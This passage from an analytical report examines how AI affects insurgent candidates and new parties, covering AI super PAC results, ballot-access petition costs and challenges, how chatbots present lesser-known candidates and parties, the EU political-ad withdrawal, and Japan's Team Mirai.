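By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet had theirs, according to CNBC. Every candidate Public First supported had won except Bores. Both groups had success rates of over 90%, but a group can achieve that without changing any results, by backing candidates who would have won anyway.

If a super PAC backs 26 candidates who each already have a 90% chance of winning, 23 or 24 will win on average even if its ads have no effect, and 25 wins would be only slightly lucky. To show that the group's money mattered, its candidates would have to win more often than their earlier chances suggested, and close races provide the best test.

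The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network, whose strategy the AI groups followed, advertised a success rate of about 92% in the 2026 elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. It spent about half of its $154.5 million supporting losing candidates.

The AI networks mostly avoided such tests in the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

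### Newcomers who gained and newcomers who lost

AI money did help some people win their first seat in Congress or the nomination for one. Leading the Future spent $500,000 on Jessica Steinmann, who won a Republican primary in Texas, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). It also spent $1.1 million on Houston Gaines and Jim Kingston, who won primaries in Georgia, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). All three ran in safe Republican districts without an incumbent, so winning the primary nearly guaranteed a seat. They were new to Congress but hardly insurgents, since Donald Trump had endorsed Steinmann, Gaines was a state legislator, and Kingston's father had been a congressman.

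Manny Rutinel, a Democrat in Colorado, is a better example of a challenger who benefited. A super PAC focused on AI regulation spent $977,000 supporting him in his primary, and Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. Rutinel won, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). But many Republicans lost that November, so the help in the primary may have mattered more than the spending against Evans. Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, received $509,000 of support in her primary but then lost to the Democratic incumbent.

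Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI super PACs support the incumbent in most cases. One AI group spent $810,000 on Susan Collins, the long-serving senator from Maine, but she lost. In Nebraska, Public First spent $263,000 to help Senator Pete Ricketts in his primary, and Fairshake later spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, the independent challenging him. Ricketts won. Osborn could not plausibly have raised as much as Fairshake spent by sending AI-written emails.

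White also looked for long-shot candidates among those the crypto and AI industries supported, and found that the major networks on both sides had backed none.

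## Ballot-access rules

Independents and new parties also have to qualify for the ballot, and AI does little to make this cheaper. In Britain the cost is small. In parts of the United States, collecting enough signatures can cost a statewide candidate more than AI is likely to save on the rest of the campaign. Rivals have also begun to use AI to find signatures they can get disqualified.

### What the rules require

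Most US states require independents and new parties to submit a petition signed by registered voters who want them on the ballot. Some states set a fixed number of signatures. Nebraska requires 4,000 for a US Senate seat, including 750 from each of its three congressional districts (Salinas, 2026, *Nebraska nonpartisan US Senate candidate Dan Osborn qualifies for November ballot*). Montana instead requires signatures equal to 4% of the votes that the last winner of the same office received, which came to 13,327 for the Senate in 2026 (Montana Secretary of State, 2026, *Information for Independent, Minor Party, and Indigent Candidates for 2026 Federal Election*). Nebraska has more people than Montana but requires less than a third as many signatures.

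Japan and Britain rely on deposits, which candidates lose if they do badly. Candidates for a single-seat district in Japan's lower house deposit ¥3 million, about $20,000, and lose it if they win less than a tenth of the vote. A new party running a national list for the upper house must field at least ten candidates, which requires at least ¥33 million in deposits. In Britain the deposit is £500, which candidates get back if they win more than 5% of the vote.

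Denmark's *Parliamentary Elections Act* requires new parties to register with declarations of support from one voter for every 175 valid votes at the last general election.

| Place and office | Signatures | Deposit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, US House, 4th District | 10,816 | none | one candidate |
| Montana, US Senate | 13,327 | none | one candidate |
| Nebraska, US Senate | 4,000 | none | one candidate |
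| Britain, House of Commons | 10 | £500 | one candidate |
| Japan, lower-house district | none | ¥3 million | one candidate |
| Denmark, parliament | about 20,400 | none | a whole party |

The Danish figure is for the next election and is based on the votes cast in March 2026. Volt Danmark's *Give us your voter declaration*, an appeal by a new party that is still collecting declarations, calls the requirement the highest barrier to democratic participation. But it amounts to about 0.6% of the vote, while Illinois requires independents to collect signatures equal to 5% of the vote in each House district. The Danish requirement is hard on a very small party because the party must meet it in full before it can run anywhere in the country.

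Early deadlines also force independents to organise before most voters are paying attention, and sometimes before the big parties have chosen their candidates. Montana's independents, for example, had to hand in their signatures by May 26, more than five months before the election.

Most US states also stop someone who loses a party primary from running as an independent in the same election, either through an outright ban or a deadline that makes it impossible to do both. Connecticut is an exception, so Senator Joe Lieberman was able to keep his seat in November 2006 after losing the Democratic primary. Montana goes further than most states by requiring anyone who has run for office there as a party's candidate, or held office under a party label, to wait a year before filing as an independent.

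A new party that gets onto the ballot may have to qualify again next time. In Wisconsin, the Green Party needed 1% of the vote for a statewide office in 2026 to keep its status, according to *Wisconsin Democratic Party Official Files Challenge to Green Party's Secretary of State* (2026) by Richard Winger, a long-time campaigner for easier ballot access. Illinois requires 5% but lets a party reach that threshold in a single district. The Working Class Party did so in the 4th District in 2024, with 5.11%, according to Winger's newsletter, Ballot Access News. In Denmark, a party's registration lasts until the next general election or for 18 months, whichever is longer, under the *Parliamentary Elections Act*.

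Getting on the ballot is usually much easier for candidates in a major party's primary. In Montana, a Republican or Democrat who pays the filing fee needs no signatures. This gives American insurgents another reason to run inside the major parties.

### What a petition costs

Seth Bodnar, a former president of the University of Montana, ran for the US Senate as an independent in 2026. His campaign needed circulators, the paid workers or volunteers who collect petition signatures. Each circulator had to complete an affidavit, and the campaign had to deliver each petition sheet to the county where its signers lived. Shinners reports in *Deadlines Loom as Independent Candidates Hit the Two-Party Wall* that the campaign said it had signatures from 52 of Montana's 56 counties.

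County officials then checked the signatures. They reject signatures from people who are not registered or who live outside the district, for example. The table gives unofficial county totals, published by the Montana Secretary of State, for three Montana candidates. It also gives the result for Byron Sigcho Lopez, a Chicago city council member who tried to run for the US House.

| Candidate | Checked | Valid | Required | Share valid |
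|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seth Bodnar, US Senate, Montana | 29,964 | 21,284 | 13,327 | 71% |
| Michael Eisenhauer, US House, Montana | 12,836 | 8,044 | 7,274 | 63% |
| Shayne Morgan, state house, Montana | 238 | 199 | 198 | 84% |
| Byron Sigcho Lopez, US House, Illinois | 17,227 | 9,594 | 10,816 | 56% |

To work out how many signatures to collect, a campaign divides the number required by the share it expects to be valid. With 71% valid, Bodnar needed about 18,800. He submitted enough to qualify even if officials had rejected more than half. Sigcho Lopez collected nearly 60% more than the law required but still fell short, because at his validity rate he needed about 19,400. Michigan judicial candidate Ariel Drissman left an even smaller margin. Officials kept Drissman off the ballot after the campaign submitted 4,716 signatures when it needed 4,000, according to Michigan News Source.

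Dan Osborn, the independent who challenged Senator Pete Ricketts in Nebraska, submitted roughly 12,500 signatures, about three times what he needed. Officials announced that at least 6,096 were valid. That may not be a full count, so we can't use it to calculate what share of his signatures were valid.

Signatures now take longer to collect. Bill Redpath, who has run petition drives for the Libertarian Party since 1990, writes in Winger's *August 2026 Ballot Access News Print Edition* that he used to expect about 750 a week from a professional circulator, before removing invalid ones, and now considers 500 a good week. He blames polarisation, which makes supporters of the big parties afraid of helping a spoiler. People also make fewer visits to post offices and libraries, many of which no longer allow petitioning at the door. If 71% of signatures were valid, one circulator collecting 500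 a week would need more than 37 weeks to reach Montana's minimum for the Senate.

No good public figure exists for what candidates pay per signature. The best guide for Montana is from Ballotpedia, which reports that the three citizens' initiatives that qualified there in 2024 spent an average of $27.42 per required signature. That figure already covers invalid signatures and a safety margin. At the same rate, 13,327 signatures would cost a candidate about $365,000, and Nebraska's 4,000 would cost about $110,000. Initiatives may pay more than candidates, and a campaign with enough volunteers could pay very little.

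In the worked example at the start, AI saved a challenger $120,000 in fixed costs. A Nebraska petition at this price would use up nearly all of that, and a Montana petition would cost three times as much. Bodnar, who had raised $2.1 million by the end of March, could afford the Montana petition, but a candidate with $200,000 could not. In Britain, a new party could run a candidate in all 650 constituencies for £325,000, or roughly $430,000, and would get some of the money back if it did well.

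Getting on the ballot costs much less for local offices. Morgan needed only 198 signatures to run for Montana's legislature, and he got one more than he needed. A few volunteers can collect that many in a couple of weekends. In races like this, candidates could easily save more by using AI to make leaflets and videos than they spend getting on the ballot.

### Which steps AI can shorten

AI can help a campaign work out the rules. When Pete Karas, a Green, petitioned to run for secretary of state in Wisconsin in 2026, a former Democratic Party officer complained that Karas had used an out-of-date form, but later withdrew the complaint. The state had changed the form a few days before petitioning began, because a new law had banned circulators from other states. Software that checked every form against the current version could have prevented the problem. A chatbot trained on the old rules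 could have caused the same mistake, so candidates still have to confirm its answers with election officials.

AI can also help decide where to send circulators, using voter lists and records of which places produced the most valid signatures. The most useful application is probably checking signatures as they come in. A campaign that compares each day's sheets with the voter list can spot a careless circulator in the first week and see how large a margin it needs. If 71% of Sigcho Lopez's signatures had been valid, as Bodnar's were, he would have had about 12,200 and met the requirement. (Illinois and Montana check signatures differently, so he may not have been able to match that rate.)

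These savings are modest, however. If better routing raised a circulator's weekly total from 500 signatures to 550, and daily checks raised the valid share from 71% to 80%, the work needed for Montana's Senate petition would fall from about 37.5 weeks to 30, or by a fifth. Circulators would still have to approach thousands of strangers in person. AI texting could find some willing signers in advance, but a circulator must usually still meet them to collect their signatures.

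A change in the law could save much more. Arizona lets voters sign candidates' petitions on a state website that verifies signatures immediately, which avoids paper petitions and most invalid signatures. Illinois would need new legislation to do the same. The Last Ward, a Chicago news outlet, called for the change after candidates for the city's school board struggled with paper petitions, according to Winger (2026), in *The Last Ward, a Chicago Publication, Advocates for Electronic Signatures*.

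Florida offers some evidence that lower requirements lead more minor-party candidates to run. Candidates for the US House there can submit signatures instead of paying a filing fee. Because the state redrew its districts in 2026, the number of signatures required fell from about 4,800 to 2,564, and candidates could collect them anywhere in the state. Seven minor-party candidates filed, the most since 1912, as Winger reports in *June 2026 Ballot Access News Print Edition* (2026). That is only one for every four districts, and other conditions in 2026 may have encouraged them to run.

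### Challenges by rivals

Some states, including Pennsylvania, do not check a petition unless somebody objects to it. If a petition contains enough signatures on its face, officials presume they are valid until voters challenge them, usually at the request of a politician or party (Redpath, 2026, *Independent Political Report Article re*). In August, people associated with Pennsylvania's Democratic Party challenged the Green Party's statewide petition, which needed 5,000 valid signatures. It was the first challenge to the number of signatures on a Green statewide petition there since 2006 (Winger, 2026, *Pennsylvania Democrats Challenge Green Party Statewide Petition*).

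In Illinois, an unchallenged petition succeeds with only a tenth of the required signatures. Another independent in Sigcho Lopez's district, Chris Getty, faced no challenge and got on the ballot. In *October 2026 Ballot Access News Print Edition* (2026), Winger argues that parties only challenge candidates who threaten them, so the full requirement applies mainly to newcomers with substantial support. If AI made challenges cheaper, parties could also challenge weaker candidates, who would then have to meet the full requirement.

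In Arizona, where private lawsuits are the only check on candidates' signatures, rivals already use AI to look for defects in petitions. Kory Langhofer, a Republican election lawyer, co-founded Signafide in 2018. Its software goes through petitions line by line and flags possible defects, and at least two people then review each one, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *Automated petition review* (2026). In 2024, 21 Arizona candidates faced challenges: 11 withdrew, courts disqualified two, and eight stayed on the ballot. *Automated petition review* does not specify how many of the challenges relied on AI.

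At least four lawsuits challenging candidates' petition signatures relied on software from Veracity Petitions, and all four failed. The plaintiffs dropped them after the candidates' lawyers found that most of the signatures the software had flagged were valid. In one case, 77 of 103 claims were baseless. In another, county officials found that 449 of 820 supposedly invalid signatures were good. These candidates had lawyers who could catch the errors, but a first-time candidate without a lawyer might have withdrawn.

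Signafide's biggest success so far came against a citizens' initiative rather than a candidate. In August 2026, Arizona's Supreme Court kept a measure to restrict school vouchers off the ballot. Its supporters had submitted more than 421,000 signatures and needed about 256,000. The state estimated from a sample that 293,000 were valid, but the opponents' review found enough further defects to defeat the measure. Langhofer told Ludden (*A ballot measure killing machine*, 2026) that the opponents could not have won the case without Signafide.

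The review still took 1,300 people and tens of thousands of hours, so AI had not made it cheap. Langhofer puts the usual price at about $1.50 per signature, or $600,000 for that petition. Reviewing a petition the size of Sigcho Lopez's would cost about $26,000, which a party could easily afford. There is no sign that his challengers used AI. A candidate could buy the same review before filing and replace the bad signatures, but this would add to an insurgent's cost of getting on the ballot.

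People made mass challenges before these products existed, and at least one candidate claimed to have used AI. In 2019 Devon Cade, a Democrat running for Philadelphia City Council, challenged 30 of his 33 rivals and said software had found forgeries in their handwriting, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Rivals can also find decisive flaws without AI. In 2018 a tip from an opponent's campaign led Maine officials to disqualify 258 of Senate candidate Max Linn's signatures, which left him ten short of the requirement, Courthouse News reports.

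Established parties sometimes help a newcomer onto the ballot, hoping to split the other side's vote. The Montana Republican Party paid a firm $100,000 to collect signatures for the Green Party in 2020 without the Greens' knowledge, according to the Associated Press (2020). More parties on the ballot can therefore reflect an established party's strategy.

### What the US Constitution allows

American courts judge these rules by a test from two Supreme Court cases. In the first, *Anderson v. Celebrezze* (1983), the Court struck down an Ohio deadline that required independent presidential candidates to file in March. It told judges to weigh the burden on voters' and candidates' rights against the specific interests the state cites, and to consider whether those interests make the burden necessary.

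*Burdick v. Takushi* (1992), which upheld Hawaii's ban on write-in votes, explained how strictly judges should review election rules. If a rule restricts rights severely, the state must have a compelling interest and draw the rule narrowly. If the restriction is reasonable and treats everyone alike, the state's ordinary interest in running elections is usually enough to justify it. The outcome therefore often depends on whether a judge considers the burden severe.

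Sigcho Lopez's lawsuit shows how hard that is to establish. He presented evidence that no Illinois House candidate who faced a challenge had met the 5% requirement since 1974. He also argued that only three House candidates in U.S. history had met a higher signature requirement than his, and that all three had more than the 90 days Illinois allows. Federal judge Franklin Valderrama upheld the rule in September 2026, reasoning that a "reasonably diligent" candidate could meet it because candidates elsewhere had collected about that many signatures. Winger objects that three successes in 138 years hardly prove this.

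States defend such rules mainly as a way to prevent crowded ballots, confused voters and spoilers. They can reasonably say that a ballot with 50 names would help nobody. Winger replies with a natural test from Illinois, where independents need only 5,000 signatures after each redistricting, in years ending in 2, and no House race in those years has had more than four candidates. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Munro v. Socialist Workers Party* (1986) that states do not have to wait for crowding to happen before they act against it.

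That ruling could matter if AI leads many more people to run, because past elections would then be a poorer guide to how crowded ballots might become, and legislators would have a better argument for raising the requirements. Judges might also see a petition as less of a burden if software made it easier to complete. Courts still strike down some rules, however. In August 2026 a federal appeals court rejected South Dakota's February deadline for initiative petitions, and Winger (2026), in *September 2026 Ballot Access News Print Edition*, expects the decision to help minor parties and independents.

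### Denmark's Synthetic Party

In May 2022, the artist collective Computer Lars and the nonprofit art and technology foundation MindFuture launched the Synthetic Party in Denmark. Its programme came from an AI model they trained on texts that Danish fringe parties had published since 1970, and its policies included a universal basic income. The party's figurehead was a chatbot called Leader Lars. According to *A.I. chatbot is leading a Danish political party and setting its policies* (Hearing, 2022), the party aimed to represent the roughly 20% of Danes who do not vote and hoped to stand in the November 2022 general election.

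The party needed 20,182 declarations of support. ForkLog, a technology news site, reported that it had four. It was not on the ballot in 2022 or at the next general election, in March 2026.

AI could supply the party with a programme and a spokesman available at all hours, but not the other 20,178 supporters it needed. The founders may not have tried very hard to find them, since one described the party as a way to imitate the political process, and Schneier and Sanders call it more of an art project than a popular movement. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of what a serious party could do with AI.

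Other small Danish parties have met the requirement. CPH Post's *Veganerpartiet gets green light to run in next general election* (2020) reports that the Vegan Party did so in September 2020. The right-wing Citizens' Party qualified for the 2026 election and won four seats with 2.1% of the vote, just above the 2% that guarantees a party its share of seats. Its leader, Lars Boje Mathiesen, was already a member of parliament.

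Danes declare support for a new party through a digital system, so the party needs no circulators to collect signatures and loses none to bad handwriting. It still has to persuade 20,000 people to support it before its first election.

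## How chatbots and platforms present lesser-known candidates

Candidates who get onto the ballot still need voters to learn about them, and some voters now ask a chatbot. Tests in 2025 and 2026 suggest that chatbots favour people and parties with a long public record, usually incumbents and big parties, though a much-discussed outsider can benefit too. A clear website is a cheap way for lesser-known candidates to offset part of this advantage. In the European Union, newcomers lost an inexpensive way to reach voters when Meta and Google stopped selling political ads there in October 2025.

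### How many voters ask

In October 2026, 21% of US adults told the pollster AP-NORC that they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) gives a much lower figure from a survey of 5,273 people that month. Wording probably explains some of the gap, since AP-NORC also counted people who only planned to use AI. In a May survey of registered voters, 15% expected to learn about candidates from a chatbot and 57% from candidates' own websites, according to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*

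Many more people see AI answers without opening a chatbot. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a Pew finding that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results.

### How a chatbot composes an answer

An AI model is trained on text collected up to a certain date, so on its own it may have no information about someone who entered politics later. Web search helps fill that gap. The chatbot turns the voter's question into search queries, and a search engine returns pages. The system picks out passages that look relevant and reliable, and the model uses them to write an answer, usually with links.

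A chatbot can leave out a newcomer at any of these steps. In California's 2026 primary, chatbots that did not search the web sometimes discussed a candidate's 2020 presidential campaign without mentioning that he was now running for governor, according to Higher Ground Labs. A first-time candidate would have no earlier campaign for them to discuss. When a chatbot does search, it may find only a few pages about a newcomer and choose older, better-known sites instead. It may also be unable to read the newcomer's own site, because some campaign pages load their text with JavaScript, which the software that collects pages for AI systems often does not run. If the site has only slogans and donation buttons, the chatbot can't use it to answer a question about health policy.

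How a chatbot presents a lesser-known candidate depends largely on what the voter asks. If the voter names the candidate, the chatbot can find the candidate's website, even if few people have heard of them. But if the voter asks who is running, or who shares their views, the chatbot first has to find the candidate's name.

### Who gets named

In January and February 2026, States United, a group that works to protect elections, asked ChatGPT and Google's AI who was running for offices in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, and Google's written summaries did so 44.4% of the time. Every written answer about Arizona's race for governor, which had at least nine candidates, was incomplete. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that answers could name the Republican and the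 Democrat but omit third-party candidates.

ChatGPT's answers about governor's races linked to Wikipedia an average of 5.6 times, while answers about candidates almost never linked to official state election sites. This favours incumbents, because sitting governors and members of Congress have Wikipedia articles, but running for office is not enough to qualify for one under the site's guidelines.

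The study was small and took place while candidates were still filing their papers. Higher Ground Labs reports better results from California, where the leading models generally listed the full field for governor. The ballot was already final, with 61 names. Chatbots can therefore include obscure candidates when they have access to a complete, final list.

Chatbots do worse in local races. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. In 48% of cases the chatbots failed to give the address's congressional district, and without the district they cannot reliably identify the incumbent's challengers for a voter. Some errors came from websites that seemed to contain AI-written mistakes.

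Even a complete list of candidates helps an unknown one only if the voter keeps reading. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes a Californian who used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to narrow the 61 candidates to two well-known Democrats, then asked how to vote strategically. Another voter wanted to stop Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor of Los Angeles, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than the challenger Nithya Raman.

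A chatbot can name the front-runners in seconds, so advice like this could lead more voters to desert candidates who seem unlikely to win, a pattern Duverger and Cox described. The chatbot may also be wrong. Raman, for example, reached the general election along with Bass.

How a voter frames a question can also exclude newcomers. A libertarian in Georgia asked ChatGPT to judge the Republican candidates for governor by their voting history, which someone who has never held office doesn't have. ChatGPT suggested Brad Raffensperger, the secretary of state.

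Chatbots are supposed to avoid recommending candidates, and they usually refuse when asked directly. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* reports that none of six AI services would name anyone when asked "who should I vote for". But NPR got lists of candidates to vote for from four of the five chatbots it tested, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

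### Which sources chatbots use

People who sell or fund campaign services produced most of the evidence on where these answers come from, and they all benefit if candidates worry about chatbots. Mike Gehrke works for GPS Impact, a consultancy that advises campaigns on AI search. Evertune sells tools for improving how clients appear in AI answers, and Orchestra, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, commissioned Evertune's election study. Higher Ground Labs invests in campaign technology.

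In *What Happened When Voters Used AI Search in the Texas Senate Primaries*, Gehrke examined AI answers about four candidates in February and early March 2026. He measured how many of the cited sources each candidate controlled, including campaign sites, official government pages and YouTube channels.

| Candidate | Office held | Share of citations controlled | Share on issue questions |
|---|---|---|---|
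| John Cornyn | US senator | about 20% | about 33% |
| Ken Paxton | state attorney general | about 19% | about 24% |
| Jasmine Crockett | US representative | about 15% | nearly 30% |
| James Talarico | state representative | at most 13% | lower still |

Paxton's campaign site said little about his policies and contained leftover placeholder text. His official presence as attorney general compensated for this, and he controlled almost as large a share as Cornyn, the incumbent. A first-time candidate with a site like Paxton's would have had nothing else to rely on. Chatbots can also draw on material from a long career, and one of the articles they cited most was a June 2000 magazine profile of Cornyn.

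Talarico controlled a smaller share than Crockett and still beat her for the Democratic nomination, so this measure is a poor predictor of who wins. The constant press coverage he received matters more. Evidence from four experienced politicians also reveals little about how chatbots treat a candidate no newspaper has covered.

Gehrke estimates that a ten-point rise in a campaign's share of citations would have given it 72,000 more appearances in AI answers' lists of sources in Texas. He takes about 1.2 million searches in a month, assumes that 60% produced an AI answer, and counts a tenth of those. An appearance in a list of sources is worth much less than a conversation or even an ad, because many people never look at the sources.

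In Georgia's Senate race, the incumbent, Jon Ossoff, fared better in chatbot answers than his challenger, the Republican congressman Mike Collins. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that chatbots repeatedly cited Ossoff's issue pages, which were detailed and clearly labelled. A challenger could gain the same advantage by publishing pages of similar quality. Evertune's broader tests are less encouraging for newcomers, because about 86% of ChatGPT's sources on the midterms were independent sites, mostly news outlets, compared with 41% for questions on all subjects. If AI companies have steered their models toward trusted news on elections, as Evertune suggests, they have protected voters from propaganda but made press coverage more valuable to candidates.

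### Whether a clear website is enough

A newcomer can arguably fix the problem for very little money, because AI can write and format a site with a separate page for each issue, and avoiding JavaScript doesn't require a consultant. The best support for this comes from Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, who gave three AI models official statements of party positions from the 2025 German and Dutch elections and asked what each party thought. When the statement was clear, the models treated all the parties almost equally well, with average scores of 94–99% for the German ones.

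In that experiment the researchers gave the model the statement, but on the open web a chatbot has to find it and choose it over other sources. In New Jersey's 2025 race for governor, the Republican Jack Ciattarelli had one of the best campaign sites that GPS Impact reviewed, scoring 74 for suitability for AI search against 66 for the site of his Democratic opponent, Mikie Sherrill. Yet when GPS Impact asked Google's AI what Ciattarelli would do about healthcare, the answer cited none of his pages and drew instead on groups that had endorsed Sherrill, according to Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant*. Sherrill was a member of Congress, and Google's AI used her official congressional site before either candidate's campaign site. About half of the citations in answers about her were to sources she controlled.

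GPS Impact blames the format of Ciattarelli's pages, which lacked the labels and question-and-answer layout that AI systems handle well. That may be right, but a site that looks clear to people can evidently still fail with AI systems.

A newcomer can also supply information to sites that chatbots often cite. In California, chatbots constantly cited the Secretary of State's page of candidate statements, but only one of the four candidates for governor that Higher Ground Labs' speakers tracked had submitted a statement. Ballotpedia profiles, local nonprofit newsrooms and public Facebook posts also influenced the answers. An unknown candidate may improve chatbots' answers about her more by filling in a Ballotpedia survey and talking to a local reporter than by paying for a website redesign.

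Gueorguieva and colleagues could find online material for only about two-thirds of the general-election candidates they looked for. Some of the rest had probably taken their sites down since the election, but others may never have had one.

A website therefore helps most when voters already know a candidate's name. If nobody else has written about her, her own pages may supply most of a chatbot's answer, which gives her more control over it than a senator has. But few people will ask about her. Yamil Velez, the Columbia political scientist who co-wrote the eight-week chatbot study, told the New York Times that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Established campaigns are reformatting their sites for chatbots too, so a newcomer who does the same may only be keeping up.

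### Voting advice and small parties

In countries with many parties, voters can ask a chatbot which one fits their views. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 29, 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online guides that match voters to parties by their answers on issues. According to its press release, *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%.

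The two parties were Geert Wilders's far-right PVV, with about 30% of first places, and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, with about 25% (Dutch News, *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns*, 2025). Several other parties almost never came first, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly (University of Amsterdam, 2025).

The chatbots seem to have sent right-leaning voters to the best-known party on the right, the PVV, and left-leaning voters to its counterpart on the left, GroenLinks-PvdA. These two parties had won the most seats at the previous election, but size alone does not seem to explain the pattern. The VVD had finished only one seat behind GroenLinks-PvdA and rarely came first. The Christian Democrats almost never did, despite being long established. Yet they more than tripled their seats in the election eight days after the authority's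 warning, while the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA both lost seats, so any influence the chatbots had was too small to prevent this.

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, ran a larger test with 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash each person's views on taxes, immigration and climate, and how much each issue mattered to them. They then compared its advice with a simple formula that uses experts' ratings of the parties:

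match = −Σ (importance × distance between voter and party)

Suppose a voter rates immigration 5 for importance and taxes 2, and her position is two points from a party's on immigration and one point away on taxes. The party scores −(5 × 2 + 2 × 1) = −12 on those issues, and the recommended party is the one whose score is closest to zero.

Gemini agreed with the formula for just under 70% of voters. But it recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of them, compared with about 19% for the formula, and the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5%. It almost never suggested the BSW, which had broken away from Die Linke and become a party only in January 2024. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data, though Gemini may also place the parties differently from the experts.

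If the bias comes from training data, it favours parties that people write about, whether or not they belong to the establishment. The AfD is an insurgent party that entered the German parliament only in 2017. A party that nobody has heard of would do worst. Small biases could matter under proportional representation. The BSW missed Germany's 5% threshold in 2025 by fewer than 10,000 votes, though there is no evidence that chatbots caused the shortfall.

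In the same test, Gemini picked a party for just over half of the voters that was closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had voted for. The improvement was largest among people with little interest in politics. Advice based on policy rather than habit could help a new or unfamiliar party, provided the chatbot has accurate information about the party's positions.

Peters and colleagues found that this knowledge matters when the evidence is poor. Given contradictory statements about the BSW or the Dutch farmers' party BBB, founded in 2019, models typically merged them into one position instead of pointing out the conflict. The researchers suspect that the models knew too little about these newer parties to notice it. Models also toned down strong political language, especially the AfD's, so an insurgent party that depends on sounding different may seem more ordinary in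 a chatbot's summary. The researchers left out parties without a significant national presence, so their findings don't cover how models treat a party before its first breakthrough.

MIT researchers who track chatbot answers about American elections said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

### The end of Meta's and Google's political ads in the EU

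A newcomer whom chatbots and journalists overlook can still pay to reach voters, but this has become harder in the European Union. A regulation that took effect there in October 2025 requires political ads to show who paid for them, how much, and which election they concern. Advertisers need people's explicit consent to target them online using personal data, and companies that break the rules can be fined up to 6% of their annual turnover. The regulation still allows political ads, but Meta and Google stopped carrying them in the EU, saying it created too much legal uncertainty.

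Parties can still post for free, which suits those with many followers. A new party has few, but it used to be able to buy ads to reach other people. At a hypothetical €5 per 1,000 views, the €60,000 that Luxembourg's Pirates spent on social media ads would buy 12 million views in a country of fewer than 700,000 people. Established parties can no longer buy these ads either, but they have members, public funding and money for posters or television. Cheap ads matter most to candidates like the Americans who advertised on Facebook in 2018 and could not afford television.

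On the other hand, big parties can no longer outspend small ones on these platforms. A newcomer whose videos spread without paid promotion may now face less competition for attention, and AI makes it cheaper to produce many videos and see which ones people share.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how the withdrawal affected small parties. Denmark's Citizens' Party, whose leader was already in parliament, won its seats five months after the ads stopped, so a new party can still win seats without them. But nobody knows how it would have done with ads. Researchers could check whether parties that had relied heavily on Meta's ads before October 2025 lost more support afterwards than similar parties that had not.

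## Organising a party with AI: Team Mirai in Japan

Team Mirai in Japan is the clearest example so far of a party that uses AI for much of its organising. It won 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house in February 2026, nine months after a software engineer founded it. AI allowed a small team to answer tens of thousands of voters' questions and write its own software. But the party still had to pay deposits and buy advertising, and its position on tax probably won it more votes than its tools did.

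### From one candidate to eleven seats

Takahiro Anno had started two AI companies and published a science fiction novel before he ran for governor of Tokyo in July 2024, aged 33, according to Asia Times (2026). He had no party behind him and no money for advertising. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that he came fifth out of 56 candidates, with more than 150,000 votes.

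Anno and others from that campaign founded Team Mirai in May 2025 (*mirai* means "future"). Two months later Anno won a seat for the party in the upper house. In January 2026 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called an early election for the lower house.

| Election | Votes | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor of Tokyo, July 2024 | over 150,000 | 2.3% | fifth of 56 |
| Upper house, July 2025 | 1.52 million | 2.6% | 1 seat |
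| Lower house, February 2026 | 3.97 million | 6.9% | 11 seats |

Team Mirai won all 11 of its seats through proportional representation, which fills 176 of the lower house's seats. The other 289 are single-seat plurality districts.

Team Mirai ended up with the 11 seats its votes had earned, because it gained two seats from another party and lost two of its own. Takaichi's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) won so many districts that it did not have enough candidates left to fill its proportional seats. It had to give up 14, and two of these went to Team Mirai, according to Asia News Network's *Japan's ruling party cedes 14 Lower House seats to other parties* (2026). Team Mirai lost two seats in Kinki, the region around Osaka, because its two candidates there had also run in districts and won less than 10% of the vote, which disqualified them.

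The party had hoped for five seats and fielded only 14 candidates, according to The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Two of them were disqualified and 11 were elected, so the party almost ran out of candidates to fill its seats.

### Answering voters

In his 2024 campaign, Anno trained an AI avatar of himself on his manifesto. It answered 8,600 questions from voters during a continuous 17-day livestream.

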